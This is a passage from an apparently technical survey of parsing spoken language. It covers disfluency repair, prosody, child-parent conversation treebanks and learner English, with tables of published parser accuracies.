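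The simpler system sometimes seemed to benefit from stress. Kando and colleagues looked at 40 units that the simpler system had parsed perfectly and wav2tree had parsed badly, and in six of them the speaker's emphasis indicated the correct tree. In one, the speaker stressed "horseback" in "horseback riding", which marks the two words as a compound, but wav2tree had attached "horseback" to "went". Six hand-picked cases can't show how often stress helps, or even that the system used it.

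Structural marks in a transcript can lower parsing accuracy when a speech recogniser has to produce them. The Naija treebank marks pauses, repairs and the ends of units with symbols, which had helped earlier parsers working from perfect transcripts. When Kabra and colleagues included the symbols in training and testing, LAS fell from 61.8 to 57.6 because the recogniser left many of them out. Kabra and colleagues suggest that the symbols don't correspond to any identifiable sound. All of these audio experiments also used recordings already cut into the treebank's units, so their scores don't reflect the accuracy that would be lost through errors in finding the boundaries.

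## Hesitations, repetitions and repairs

Even a perfect transcript with correct boundaries contains words that the speaker didn't want to keep. People hesitate, repeat themselves and change their minds mid-sentence, so a word-for-word transcript can include phrases like "a flight to Boston, uh, I mean, to Denver". Edited writing hardly ever contains these, so a parser trained on it has almost no examples to learn from. How much accuracy a parser loses on these disfluencies depends on whether it has trained on conversation.

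### The parts of a repair

Most work on parsing speech uses an analysis from Elizabeth Shriberg's 1994 thesis, which divides a repair into three parts. Jamshid Lou, Wang and Johnson (2019), in *Neural Constituency Parsing of Speech Transcripts*, describe the parts and give the labels they have in Switchboard's phrase-structure trees:

| Part | Example | Technical term | Label in Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|
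| Abandoned words | to Boston | reparandum | EDITED |
| Editing phrase | uh, I mean | interregnum | INTJ for "uh", PRN for "I mean" |
| Replacement | to Denver | repair | ordinary phrase labels |

Many repairs have no editing phrase. A repair is a *repetition* if the replacement is identical to the abandoned words ("to, to Denver") and a *correction* if it differs. In a *restart*, the speaker drops the sentence and begins another without replacing the abandoned words.

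A dependency tree has to show the same thing with links. *Investigating large language models for their competence in extracting grammatically sound sentences* (2024) explains that in UD, a pause or filler has the relation *discourse*, and the abandoned words depend on their correction with the relation *reparandum*. The next table compares the UD tree with an invented but plausible result from a parser trained on writing.

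| Word | UD tree | Parser trained on writing |
|---|---|---|
| a | flight, det | flight, det |
| flight | root | root |
| to | Boston, case | Boston, case |
| Boston | Denver, reparandum | flight, nmod (modifier) |
| uh | Denver, discourse | Boston, flat (part of a name) |
| I | mean, nsubj | mean, nsubj |
| mean | Denver, parataxis | flight, acl:relcl (relative clause) |
| to | Denver, case | Denver, case |
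| Denver | flight, nmod | mean, obl (modifier of a verb) |

Each step towards the wrong tree is reasonable for written text. "To Boston" is a normal modifier of "flight", and "I mean to Denver" has the same shape as the relative clause in "a flight I took to Denver". Honnibal and Johnson give this as one reason why disfluent sentences are hard to parse: abandoned words often seem to have grammatical links with the rest of the sentence. Four of the nine heads are wrong, so the UAS is 56%. One of the four belongs to "Denver", a word the speaker meant to keep, and a program that relied on this tree would take Boston to be the destination. (Treebanks differ in how they label phrases like "I mean".)

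Abandoned words make up about 5.9% of Switchboard, according to a count cited in *LARD* (2022), and more than half of the disfluencies are plain repetitions. The share depends on what one counts. *Multi-Task Learning for Domain-General Spoken Disfluency Detection in Dialogue Systems* (2018) reports that about 4% of tokens are in disfluency structures, but its scheme tags the start of the replacement instead of the abandoned words. The 5.9% figure would be higher if it included fillers and phrases like "you know".

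### Removing disfluencies before parsing

Charniak and Johnson proposed the simplest method in 2001. A classifier marks each word it predicts the speaker abandoned, a program deletes the marked words, and a parser trained on text without disfluencies analyses the rest. In the example, the parser would receive only "a flight to Denver", which is no harder to parse than a phrase from a newspaper.

The best clue for the classifier is that the replacement is often a *rough copy* of the abandoned words, with the same or similar words in much the same order. In Switchboard's training data, more than 60% of the abandoned words are exact copies of words in the replacement. Older parsers couldn't use this clue because they scored grammatical relations between words, whereas "to Boston" and "to Denver" are related by similarity. Jamshid Lou and colleagues report that conventional parsers typically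 found no abandoned words.

With this method, the parser can't recover a word that the classifier has wrongly deleted. A classifier can also score well on individual words but make mistakes in many sentences. Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026), in *Mind the Pause*, trained a classifier for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. On real Bengali interviews its F-measure was 92.4, but it labelled every word correctly in only 33% of the sentences. They point out that even correct deletions can leave a sentence ungrammatical, so they use the classifier's labels as hints for a language model that rewrites the whole sentence.

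### An action that undoes attachments

Honnibal and Johnson combined the two steps in one transition-based parser. The simplest parsers of this type can't undo a choice, which is a serious handicap when speakers correct themselves. In "she flew, uh, drove home", the parser can reasonably make "she" the subject of "flew", because only the words that follow show that the speaker has abandoned "flew". Honnibal and Johnson therefore added an action called *Edit*. It marks the top word of the stack and any dependents to its right as abandoned, and deletes all links to and from these words. It also puts the top word's left dependents back on the stack, so that the parser can attach them to a new head.

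Their parser creates links between the top word of the stack and the next unread word. A simple rule removes "uh" before parsing starts.

| Action | Stack afterwards | Words left | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| shift | she | flew drove home | |
| left-arc | empty | flew drove home | flew → she |
| shift | flew | drove home | |
| edit | she | drove home | "flew" abandoned, its link to "she" deleted |
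| left-arc | empty | drove home | drove → she |
| shift | drove | home | |
| right-arc | drove, home | none | drove → home |

The parser then takes "home" off the stack and links "drove" to the root. Honnibal and Johnson also gave it features for rough copies, such as the number of matching words at the start of the two phrases. The table shows what each addition contributed on the development data. The F-measure is calculated on abandoned words, and the UAS only on the words that remain.

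| Version | F-measure, abandoned words | UAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parser with a label for abandoned words | 74.5 | 89.9 |
| With features for rough copies and similar clues | 81.3 | 90.5 |
| With the Edit action as well | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Gold annotation used to remove every disfluency | 100 | 91.7 |

The parser used the Edit action 2,558 times and marked 2,706 words as abandoned, 92% of them correctly. It returned 1,132 words to the stack, then later marked about half of these as abandoned and gave the other half a new head, so deleting or keeping them all would not have worked.

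On the test data, the parser reached a UAS of 90.5 and an F-measure of 84.1. Honnibal and Johnson compared it with two systems that removed disfluencies first. The system that was better at finding abandoned words led to slightly worse trees (a UAS of 90.1, against 90.3 for the other). Honnibal and Johnson suggest that the other system's detector left sentences that were more grammatical because it included a language model based on syntax. Parsing accuracy can therefore depend as much on which words a detector gets wrong as on how many.

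### Abandoned words as labelled phrases

Newer parsers no longer need a special action. Jamshid Lou and colleagues took a neural phrase-structure parser designed for written text and trained it on Switchboard, with EDITED as one label among many. The parser scores trees as a graph-based dependency parser does, but with labelled phrases in place of links:

s(T) = Σ s(i, j, l)

where i and j are the positions at which the phrase starts and ends and l is its label. For "to Boston", the score with the label EDITED competes with the score as an ordinary prepositional phrase. The abandoned words stay in the tree, and a later program can decide whether to use them.

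The parser's encoder uses *self-attention*, which compares each word directly with every other word in the sentence. Jamshid Lou and colleagues believe this is how it picks up rough copies. In their pilot experiments, similar parsers with recurrent networks, which process words one after another, were much worse at finding disfluencies. The grammatical information in the training trees also helped. When they removed everything except the disfluency labels, the F-measure for abandoned words fell from 87.5 to 82.5 on the development data.

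Jamshid Lou and Johnson (2020), in *Improving Disfluency Detection by Self-Training a Self-Attentive Model*, then added more conversational training data. They trained a parser on Switchboard's 98,000 annotated sentences and used it to parse 835,000 sentences from Fisher, another collection of telephone calls. They then trained a new parser on 40% automatic trees and 60% human-made ones. The same procedure with written text, including human-made trees for newspaper articles and the Brown corpus, brought no significant improvement. Finally, they averaged the phrase scores of four such parsers.

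| System | F-measure, abandoned words | UAS | F-measure, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal first, detector with a syntactic language model | 82.1 | 90.3 | |
| Removal first, detector without one | 83.9 | 90.1 | |
| Honnibal and Johnson | 84.1 | 90.5 | |
| Jamshid Lou and colleagues | 86.9 | | 92.7 |
| Jamshid Lou and Johnson, one parser | 89.2 | | 93.5 |
| Jamshid Lou and Johnson, four parsers | 90.6 | | 93.9 |

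The last row was the best joint result on Switchboard when it came out in 2020. Only the first column can be used to compare all the systems.

The four parsers together missed 6% of the abandoned words, but about one in eight of the words they marked was not abandoned, so deleting everything they marked would remove some of what the speaker meant to say. All the systems worked on text without punctuation or cut-off words such as "wou-", which speech recognisers don't normally produce. With both included, the best version of the 2019 parser scored 3.5 points higher on abandoned words. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) reports that errors in the original transcripts also affect the scores, and provides new annotations for more careful transcripts.

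The overall F-measure looks better than it would if repetitions were rarer. Jamshid Lou and Johnson examined 158 disfluencies from 100 sentences:

| Type | Number | Trained on Switchboard only | With automatic Fisher trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 90 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Correction | 54 | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| Restart | 14 | 82.0 | 87.8 |

Repetitions caused few errors even before the extra training, and almost all of the improvement came from the other two types. One correction that only the newer parser found was "they're not they do not use it wisely". The sample is small, particularly for restarts, but corrections matter most when someone needs to know what the speaker finally meant, such as whether the flight goes to Boston or Denver.

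Repeated words also do little harm to language models that take speech as input. In *VocalBench-DF* (2025), four systems kept at least 96% of their normal score when words were repeated. When sounds were repeated inside words, the figure fell as low as 48%, probably because the systems no longer recognised the words.

### Training on writing and on conversation

All the parsers above were trained on Switchboard. In *On the Role of Style in Parsing Speech with Neural Models*, Tran, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tested parsing without that training. They used the same kind of neural parser with BERT, an encoder pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and changed only the training treebank. The scores are F-measures for phrases on Switchboard's development data.

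| Training treebank | Score on Switchboard |
|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 77.5 |
| Switchboard | 93.2 |
| Both | 93.4 |

The drop on Switchboard is almost 16 points. Pretraining on writing did little to reduce it, judging by the 74.0 that McClosky and colleagues' newspaper-trained parser scored on Switchboard in 2006, though the two test set-ups may differ. Adding the newspaper treebank to the Switchboard training data brought no significant gain either. Part of the drop comes from the labels. Newspaper trees contain no EDITED phrases, so a parser trained on them gets at least one phrase wrong in every repair, however well it handles the other words.

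Tran and colleagues also studied whether text read aloud could replace conversation as training data. They took parsers trained on Switchboard and trained some further on 8,000 newspaper sentences read aloud, using parse trees from an automatic parser. They then tested both versions on conversation and on other news sentences read aloud.

| Last training data | Input | Conversation | Read news |
|---|---|---|---|
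| Conversation | words | 92.86 | 92.35 |
| Read news | words | 80.60 | 93.92 |
| Conversation | words and prosody | 93.04 | 92.58 |
| Read news | words and prosody | 80.36 | 94.17 |

The extra training on read news raised the parser's score on news by 1.6 points but lowered its score on conversation by 12.3, even though it had already learned from Switchboard conversations. The parser trained only on conversation did well on both. Tran and colleagues conclude that conversation is more useful for training a general parser, and suggest this is because its prosody is more varied.

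Prosody can't be the main reason, because the same asymmetry appears when the input is words alone. Another explanation is that the encoder, BERT, had already processed a lot of written text, so a parser trained on Switchboard could draw on both styles. The newspaper sentences added little new information and gave the parser thousands of examples without repairs.

### What pitch and pauses add

Speakers often signal a repair by the way they break off, so one would expect prosody to help most with disfluencies. Tran and colleagues gave their parser the length of each word, the pauses around it, and a vector computed from pitch and loudness. On the Switchboard test data, these are the results with BERT:

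| Sentences | Number | Words only | Words and prosody |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,901 | 92.86 | 93.04 |
| With abandoned words or interjections | 3,823 | 91.92 | 92.06 |
| Without either | 2,078 | 94.89 | 95.16 |

Prosody improved the score by about 0.2 points, but the gain on disfluent sentences was not statistically significant. The gain on those sentences was significant with ELMo, an older and weaker encoder. A good encoder seems to find most repairs from the words alone, so prosody adds less. Prosody was more useful for deciding where verb phrases attach, where it reduced errors by about 20%.

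Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, reached a similar result without measuring parsing accuracy. They asked how much the length of words and pauses reduces uncertainty about a sentence's tree. With H(S) for the uncertainty about the tree and H(S | P) for what remains once the prosody is known, the information that prosody carries is

I(P, S) = H(S) − H(S | P)

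For a corpus of unscripted video calls, H(S) was 37.2 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Knowing how long each word lasted lowered it by roughly 9%, to 33.7. Knowing the words lowered it to 5.25, and adding their durations gave no further reduction (5.30). Min and colleagues warn that their method may miss a small contribution because it combines text and prosody imperfectly. Even so, the words already appear to contain most of what prosody reveals about grammar, which fits the small gains on Switchboard.

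### How much of the loss disfluencies cause

Disfluencies lower the score of a parser trained on conversation by about two points. Honnibal and Johnson's ordinary parser gained 1.8 points of UAS when they removed every disfluency, and their final version scored only 0.8 points below that level. Tran and colleagues report a score 2.0 points lower for all sentences than for those without abandoned words or interjections. Removing disfluencies from Slovenian speech produced gains of similar size.

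Sentence length may explain some of the difference between fluent and disfluent sentences. Speakers have more opportunities to hesitate in longer sentences, which are also harder to parse, as Caines and colleagues' results by length suggested. Given only the words, Tran and colleagues' parser scored 96.5 on sentences of up to ten words and 91.1 on longer ones, a bigger gap than the 3 points between fluent and disfluent sentences. They did not compare fluent and disfluent sentences of the same length.

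Min and colleagues compared how much information prosody carries about syntax in disfluent and fluent sentences. Word durations carried 3.91 nats of information about the syntax tree in disfluent sentences and 3.31 in fluent ones. But the disfluent sentences were also longer, averaging 17.9 words against 12.0, and most of the difference disappeared when the researchers matched sentences by length. Adding disfluency to a statistical model that already included sentence length explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation.

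This is a good reason to distrust comparisons that ignore length, but it doesn't show that disfluencies don't hurt parsing accuracy. Min and colleagues counted only fillers and immediate repetitions, and they filtered out restarts at the beginning of sentences. Their trees also came from an automatic parser that had not been trained on spoken genres. If repairs led that parser to build wrong trees, the study would have treated them as correct.

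A parser trained on writing probably loses much more than two points to disfluencies, but none of these studies measured the loss. Measuring it would require running a newspaper-trained parser on the same conversations with and without the disfluencies. If the parser attached every abandoned word wrongly, it would lose 5.9 points of UAS. If each of those errors also caused one on a neighbouring word, the loss would be about 12 points. Leaving aside the mismatched rules for heads, Caines and colleagues found a gap of about 15 points between telephone speech and web text, so disfluencies could account for little more than a third of it or for much of it. Conversation between parents and young children can help narrow this range, because it contains few disfluencies.

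### The case for keeping disfluencies

Removing disfluencies from a transcript often helps the programs that use it. Kumar and colleagues found that disfluencies lowered machine translation quality by 2 to 4.7 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Answers to questions about the text scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on a five-point scale.

Abandoned words can carry information that the rest of the sentence depends on. In "I called my sister, I mean, she called me", deleting the abandoned words leaves "she called me", and nobody can tell who "she" is. A parse tree that keeps "I called my sister" and labels it *reparandum* or EDITED preserves that information.

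In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) argue that disfluencies also convey something about the speaker's emotions. They chose 80 Switchboard passages with several disfluencies each and asked 18 people to name the emotions they perceived and rate their strength from 0 to 5. For each passage, different people heard the recording, read a full transcript or read a transcript without the disfluencies.

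| Measure | Recording | Full transcript | Cleaned transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions, share of all labels | 30% | 39% | 34% |
| Average strength of negative emotions | 2.49 | 2.68 | 2.78 |
| Agreement on negative, neutral or positive | 60.5% | 60.6% | 67.3% |

Readers rated negative emotions as slightly stronger in the cleaned transcripts than in the full ones, by 0.29 points for sadness and 0.21 for fear. They also agreed with one another more often about the cleaned versions. Züfle and colleagues see the disagreement over the full versions as a sign that disfluencies are open to interpretation, which a translator should leave to the listener.

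The differences are small, and they don't all support keeping disfluencies in a transcript. If the recording is the best guide to what the speaker felt, the full transcript is closer to it in how strong negative emotions seemed, but the cleaned transcript is closer in how often people perceived them. A written "uh" loses the tone of voice that made it sound thoughtful or nervous. The experiment shows that removing disfluencies changes how people read a passage, but it doesn't show that the full transcript gives a more accurate impression.

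Züfle and colleagues also had the 80 passages translated into eight languages and used them to test translation systems. False starts and self-repairs caused most of the loss in quality, while fillers and phrases like "you know" mattered much less. When a system failed to preserve a disfluency, it usually left it out. Readers of live captions may prefer this, since disfluencies take time to read. In a meeting, however, omitting disfluencies can make a hesitant speaker sound certain.

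## Fragments, names and lists in everyday conversation

Parsers trained on writing also make mistakes on speech that contains no hesitations or repairs. People at home call each other by name, answer in one or two words, list things and add "don't you" to the end of a statement. These patterns are rare in edited text, where the same string of words would usually have a different grammatical structure.

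Conversations between young children and their parents are full of fragments, names and lists. In *Data-driven Parsing Evaluation for Child-Parent Interactions*, Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2023) annotated 44,744 utterances from ten children aged 18 to 66 months and their parents. They largely followed the Universal Dependencies (UD) guidelines and removed all punctuation except apostrophes, because speakers don't pronounce it. The transcripts came from CHILDES, a large archive of conversations with children.

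### Four utterances and their trees

The next table shows typical errors. Liu and Prud’hommeaux report the first three, and Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CAIT*, report errors like the fourth.

| Utterance | Word | UD tree | Parser trained on writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam eat your soup | Adam | eat, vocative | eat, nsubj (subject) |
| | eat | root | root |
| | your | soup, nmod:poss (possessive) | soup, nmod:poss |
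| | soup | eat, obj | eat, obj |
| orange grape apple | orange | root | apple, compound |
| | grape | orange, conj (list item) | apple, compound |
| | apple | orange, conj | root |
| Adam home | Adam | home, nsubj | home, compound |
| | home | root | root |
| you like that book don't you | you | like, nsubj | like, nsubj |
| | like | root | root |
| | that | book, det | book, det |
| | book | like, obj | like, obj |
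| | do | like, parataxis (loosely added clause) | like, ccomp (complement clause) |
| | n't | do, advmod | do, advmod |
| | you | do, nsubj | do, nsubj |

In the first utterance, the parser analyses a request to Adam as a statement about him. Every head is still right, so the UAS is 100% and only the LAS drops, to 75%. "Adam home" also has a UAS of 100%, but its LAS is 50%. The list scores worst because all three heads are wrong. The parser treats it as an English compound, whose head is the last noun, but UD makes the first item the head of a list.

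Each of the wrong parse trees would be reasonable for newspaper text. "Adam home" looks like the compound noun "Bush administration", and in writing, a clause that follows a verb is often its complement.

The annotators sometimes had to guess too. In "Momma try it", a young child could be asking her mother to try something or saying that her mother is trying it. Liu and Prud'hommeaux treated the name as a vocative, a word that addresses someone, wherever that made sense, because young children often leave out the subject. The two annotators rarely disagreed, scoring 0.97 where 1 is perfect agreement, but they were applying the same rule.

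### How often a name addresses someone

A parser that mistakes "Adam" for a subject does so because names are often subjects in its training data. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* give the grammatical relations of all the proper names in a treebank of child-parent conversation. The table compares these with the Universal Dependencies counts for the English Web Treebank and a treebank of learner essays.

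| Role of the name | Web text | Learner essays | Child-parent conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocative | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| Subject | 12% | 11% | 19% |
| Part of a compound | 18% | 18% | 2% |

Among names that are either vocatives or subjects, only 6% are vocatives in web text, compared with 57% in the conversations. This difference in how often each label occurs is called label shift. The transcripts also lack the comma that would set off a vocative in writing, as in "Guys, take it easy!", the example in an older Universal Dependencies guideline. In a newspaper, the verb ending in "Adam eats" would help show that Adam is the subject, but small children often drop such endings.

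Fragments cause a similar shift. According to Universal Dependencies (UD), a noun is the main word of 27% of utterances in the conversations and 6% of those in web text. Some of these nouns belong to full clauses such as "this is my side", where UD treats "side" as the main word. But at least 5,700 of the 9,693 nouns have no form of "be" attached. They are the main words of answers, labels for things, lists and clauses like "I girl", where the child left out the verb.

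### Training on web text, tweets or learner essays

Liu and Prud’hommeaux trained several parsers on three kinds of writing and tested them on the conversations. The scores below are LAS for the best parser trained on each treebank. The first column of scores is for test text from the same treebank. The web-trained parser's score for parents is approximate.

| Training treebank | Its own kind of text | Parents | Children |
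|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 92 | 83.9 | 79.4 |
| Tweets | 80 | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| Web text | 91 | 80–82 | 76.5 |

The web-trained parser did worst, by 2 to 4 points on parents' speech, even though its treebank is more than eight times the size of the tweet treebank. The tweet-trained parser was more accurate on parents' speech than on tweets.

The error counts suggest that the web-trained parser trailed the parsers trained on tweets and learner essays largely because it mislabelled "'s", rather than because web text is less like conversation overall. In utterances with a shortened "is", such as "who's that", it often labelled the "'s" as a subject, which gave the same word two subjects. This and a similar mistake with the auxiliary "'s" made up about a quarter of its errors, or nearly 5 points of LAS. Without them, it might have matched the other two parsers. Vocatives can't explain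 the learner-trained parser's lead, because the whole learner treebank contains only 16, according to Universal Dependencies.

Liu and Prud'hommeaux trace the double subjects to five wrongly annotated sentences in the web treebank. Five seems a small number to cause so many errors, since the treebank has well over 10,000 sentences. But the parser's design does allow double subjects. Like the biaffine parser it is based on, it labels each link separately, so nothing stops it from using the subject label twice.

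For the better parsers, Liu and Prud’hommeaux list these confusions in the speech of parents whose children were 18 to 30 months old:

| Gold annotation | Typical parser output | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Possessive, as in "my book" | general noun modifier | 13.1% |
| Items in a list, or repeated words | compound | 9.1% |
| Vocative or discourse marker | main word, subject or object | 7.7% |

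In the last group, the parser made the first word of the utterance its root in 55% of cases, as with "hahaha" in "hahaha I see". It made a vocative, such as "Sarah" in "sit Sarah", the subject in 23% and the object in 12%. (Liu and Prud'hommeaux don't always state what a percentage is a share of, but these figures only add up as shares of the group.) The same confusions appeared in the children's speech, along with two-word utterances like "Adam home".

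Disfluencies account for little of the web-trained parser's drop of about 10 points from web text to parents' speech. Labels for repairs, restarts and disfluent repetitions together made up 0.86% of the relations in Liu and Prud'hommeaux's data, averaged across the children. The share of abandoned words is higher, because an abandoned phrase gets only one such label however many words it contains. But even if each label stood for three wrong links, the score would fall by less than 3 points.

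Liu and Prud'hommeaux also trained a parser on speech from nine families and tested it on the tenth. LAS for parents ranged from 93.2 to 97.6. They warn against comparing these scores directly with the web-trained parser's scores, which ignored their special labels for disfluencies, but those labels are too rare to account for a gap of more than 9 points. The parents' speech is, if anything, easier to parse than web text, so the web-trained parser's loss of accuracy comes from its training data, including the annotation rules it learned.

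### Age, length and missing words

Accuracy on the children's speech rose with age, mainly between 18 and 48 months. At the later ages it averaged about 88, close to the 89 for parents' speech.

Liu and Prud'hommeaux used a regression to separate the effects of age and utterance length on accuracy, because children's utterances get longer with age and longer utterances tended to have lower scores. LAS rose with age (a coefficient of 0.03) and fell slightly with each extra word (−0.007). The direction of both effects is believable. They conclude that age matters much more, but the two coefficients are in different units and can't be compared directly. There were also few long utterances to learn from, since 95% of the children's had fewer than ten words.

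Age probably has an effect because older children leave out fewer words. In *Dependency Parsing Evaluation for Low-resource Spontaneous Speech*, Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2021) had earlier studied about 1,000 words of speech from one child, Eve, at each of four ages. They trained their first parser on the English Web Treebank and another on about 4,200 words from Eve's parents.

| Eve's age | Words per utterance | UAS, web-trained | LAS, web-trained | LAS, parent-trained |
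|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.4 | 84.9 | 68.1 | 66.0 |
| 21 months | 3.0 | 74.2 | 59.4 | 66.1 |
| 24 months | 3.7 | 89.9 | 80.6 | 87.2 |
| 27 months | 4.4 | 86.3 | 79.9 | 83.9 |

At 18 months, the web-trained parser found the right head for 85% of the words but often gave the link the wrong label. In "Eve writing", it correctly attached "Eve" to "writing" but labelled "Eve" a compound or an adjective instead of the subject. Lists and repetitions such as "writing a b c" contributed to the low scores at 21 months. The parser trained on the parents' speech did better at three of the four ages, although the web treebank is 48 times larger. With 1,000 words per age, the margin of error on each score is about 3 points, so the two parsers are tied in the first row.

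Some fragments have no single correct parse. "Man no spoon" could mean that the man has no spoon, refer to a man with no spoon, or be an exclamation followed by "no spoon", and each reading has a different tree. Context sometimes helps. When a parent asks "do you like this" and the child answers "like this", "like" is a verb, but on its own it could just as well be a preposition. These parsers receive one utterance at a time, so they can't use the parent's question to interpret the child's answer.

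### A parser for child-parent conversation

A larger treebank made it possible to train a parser properly on this kind of speech. In *UD-English-CHILDES*, Yang, Ju and colleagues (2025) merged both of Liu and Prud'hommeaux's treebanks with a third and made about 8,000 corrections. The combined treebank has 48,183 utterances from conversations with 11 children. It also has far more questions than most treebanks, with 45 for every 100 statements, compared with 9 in the mixed-genre corpus GUM.

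CAIT, released in May 2026, is a set of tools built on this treebank. Padovani and colleagues compared its parser with the widely used Stanza, whose ready-made English model was trained on several general treebanks, mostly of writing but with some conversation from GUM. They also trained Stanza's default design on the child-parent treebank. The last column gives the share of utterances with every head and label right.

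| Parser | Training data | UAS | LAS | Utterances without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza, ready-made | general English | 89.2 | 85.2 | 64.1% |
| Stanza, default design | child-parent | 93.4 | 90.3 | 73.4% |
| CAIT's parser | child-parent | 94.9 | 92.5 | 78.2% |

CAIT's parser scored 7.3 points higher than off-the-shelf Stanza, but not all of this gain comes from the training data, because CAIT's parser also uses a large pretrained encoder, RoBERTa-large. Judging by the middle row, the data seem to account for about 5 points and the stronger design for the other 2.

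These scores can't be compared with those of Liu and Prud'hommeaux, because Yang and colleagues added a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark to the end of each utterance, but no commas. According to Universal Dependencies, punctuation makes up 16% of the tokens, and a final mark is easy to attach once the parser has found the main word. If both parsers attached every mark correctly, their scores on the words alone would be about 82 and 91, a wider gap than the published one.

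The gains were largest in very short utterances:

| Length in words | Children, Stanza | Children, CAIT | Parents, Stanza | Parents, CAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| 4–6 | 84.7 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 94.2 |
| 7–10 | 84.4 | 92.3 | 86.7 | 93.1 |
| More than 10 | 83.7 | 89.2 | 85.2 | 92.0 |

Off-the-shelf Stanza did worst on the shortest utterances. In Caines and colleagues' telephone data, which has many one-word replies, short units were instead by far the easiest. A child's two-word utterance may be a name and a request, a subject without its verb, or the start of a list.

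Padovani and colleagues found clear improvements for *conj*, *vocative* and *parataxis*, the relations in the trees above, and for *reparandum*, as in "I'm sure I'm sure". With "purple blue green", for example, off-the-shelf Stanza usually made the last word the root and treated the others as its modifiers, whereas CAIT's parser parsed the words as a list.

The new parser also makes mistakes that a parser trained on newspapers would probably avoid. In "Now I need the blue one", it treated "now" as a discourse marker like "well". In "Mommy fix a paper", it labeled "Mommy" as a vocative, while the annotators had labeled it as the subject.

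### Labelling conventions and the measured gain

A parser trained on this treebank learns both how families talk and how a few annotators chose to label their speech. In Eve's data, 9.7% of the differences between the web-trained parser and the annotation of her parents' speech concerned phrases like "grape juice", which the parser labelled as compounds and the annotation as a noun with a modifier. Another 9.9% concerned words like "off" in "tear it off", which one labelled as a verb particle and the other as an adverb. Liu and Prud’hommeaux didn't regard these differences as serious, since the parser was consistent and a simple rule could convert its labels. Vocatives and discourse markers accounted for another 14.4% of the differences. In "who are you calling Eve", the parser treated Eve as the person being called, and no rule can correct that without information about what the speaker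 meant.

The choice between "compound" and "modifier", or between "particle" and "adverb", affects the label but not the head, so UAS can roughly separate real progress from differences in labelling convention. CAIT's parser gained 5.7 points of UAS and 7.3 points of LAS over ready-made Stanza, so more than three quarters of the improvement was in finding heads. UAS misses some real progress on vocatives, which often have the right head already, and it still includes the effects of conventions that change heads, such as the treatment of repeated words. Liu and Prud'hommeaux annotate "no no no" as a list with the first "no" as its head, but other annotators might have chosen differently. Yang and colleagues themselves changed the label for strings like "ha ha ha ha".

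Padovani and colleagues also found outright mistakes in the gold annotation. About 3.5% of possessives such as "his" are labeled as articles, and about 5% of noun pairs like "tomato soup" have the wrong modifier label. Going by the treebank's counts for these relations, the two mistakes affect about one word in a thousand, too few to matter for the overall score.

Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't remove shared conventions either. The four test children do not appear in the training data, so the parser couldn't learn their families' favourite phrases. Padovani and colleagues describe the test collections as different, but three of the four children come from collections that also supplied training data. The same transcribers' habits may therefore appear in both sets.

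Material that other people annotated for other purposes gives better evidence of real progress. Padovani and colleagues ran both parsers on 583 relative clauses, such as "that I made" in "the cake that I made", which researchers had marked by hand in a study of how children acquire them. Ready-made Stanza found 490 and CAIT's parser found 537, so CAIT's parser missed half as many (46 rather than 93). Those researchers had not used the treebank's guidelines, so a parser could hardly gain 8 percentage points just by copying the treebank's labels. The count leaves out other clauses that either parser wrongly marked as relative.

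In a second test, Padovani and colleagues used each parser's trees to sort 1,000 hand-labelled utterances into types such as questions, commands and fragments. Accuracy was 92.3% with CAIT's parser and 89.8% with Stanza. For most types, accuracy differed little between the parsers, but for utterances with more than one clause it was 90.2% with CAIT's parser and 73.8% with Stanza. Stanza often missed the second clause in sentences like "that's what she said", even though every word in them is common in writing.

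## Learner language: what grammatical errors do to a parser

Adults learning a language leave out words too, though usually not the same ones as young children. "Yesterday I buy book in shop" has a verb in the wrong tense and lacks two articles. Speakers of Russian or Chinese often omit articles because their languages have none. Learners also use the wrong verb ending ("he go"), the wrong form of a word ("some different" for "some differences") or the wrong word order, and drop prepositions or add needless ones.

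Huang, Murakami and colleagues (2018), in *Dependency parsing of learner English*, counted 1,131 errors in 1,000 sentences by learners at 16 levels of proficiency, or about nine errors per 100 words. Almost half of the sentences contained no errors, and the learners' sentences were much shorter than newspaper sentences. Errors make learner text harder to parse, but short sentences about everyday topics make it easier, so a single score for learner text combines the two effects.

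### One sentence, as written and as meant

The right tree for an ungrammatical sentence can be based on what the learner wrote or what the learner presumably meant. In *Universal Dependencies for Learner English*, Berzak, Kenney and colleagues (2016) present a treebank with one tree for each original sentence and another for its corrected version. For the originals, they followed a principle they call *literal reading*, which means analysing the words as the learner used them.

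One learner wrote "I have to ask you the money", without "for". The table gives the two trees, using the current UD relation names.

| Word | As written | As meant |
|---|---|---|
| I | have, nsubj | have, nsubj |
| have | root | root |
| to | ask, mark | ask, mark |
| ask | have, xcomp | have, xcomp |
| you | ask, iobj (indirect object) | ask, obj |
| for | (missing) | money, case |
| the | money, det | money, det |
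| money | ask, obj | ask, obl (modifier of a verb) |

In the literal tree, "ask you the money" has the same structure as "give you the money". The learner's seven words have the same heads in both trees, but "you" and "money" have different labels. A parser that produced the intended analysis would score 100% UAS and 71% LAS on the original sentence.

Berzak and colleagues chose literal reading partly so that researchers could compare learners' sentences with the grammar of their first languages. For instance, the Spanish verb *pedir* ("to ask for") takes the thing requested as its direct object, so the literal tree above shows the normal structure in Spanish, though this learner may not have spoken Spanish.

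The annotators made some exceptions to literal reading. In "we where invited", they treated "where" as a misspelling of "were", because a tree with a real "where" would make no sense. But they took "stuffs" literally and tagged it as a plural noun, although standard English has no such plural. Other learner treebanks make different exceptions.

### The same essays with and without errors

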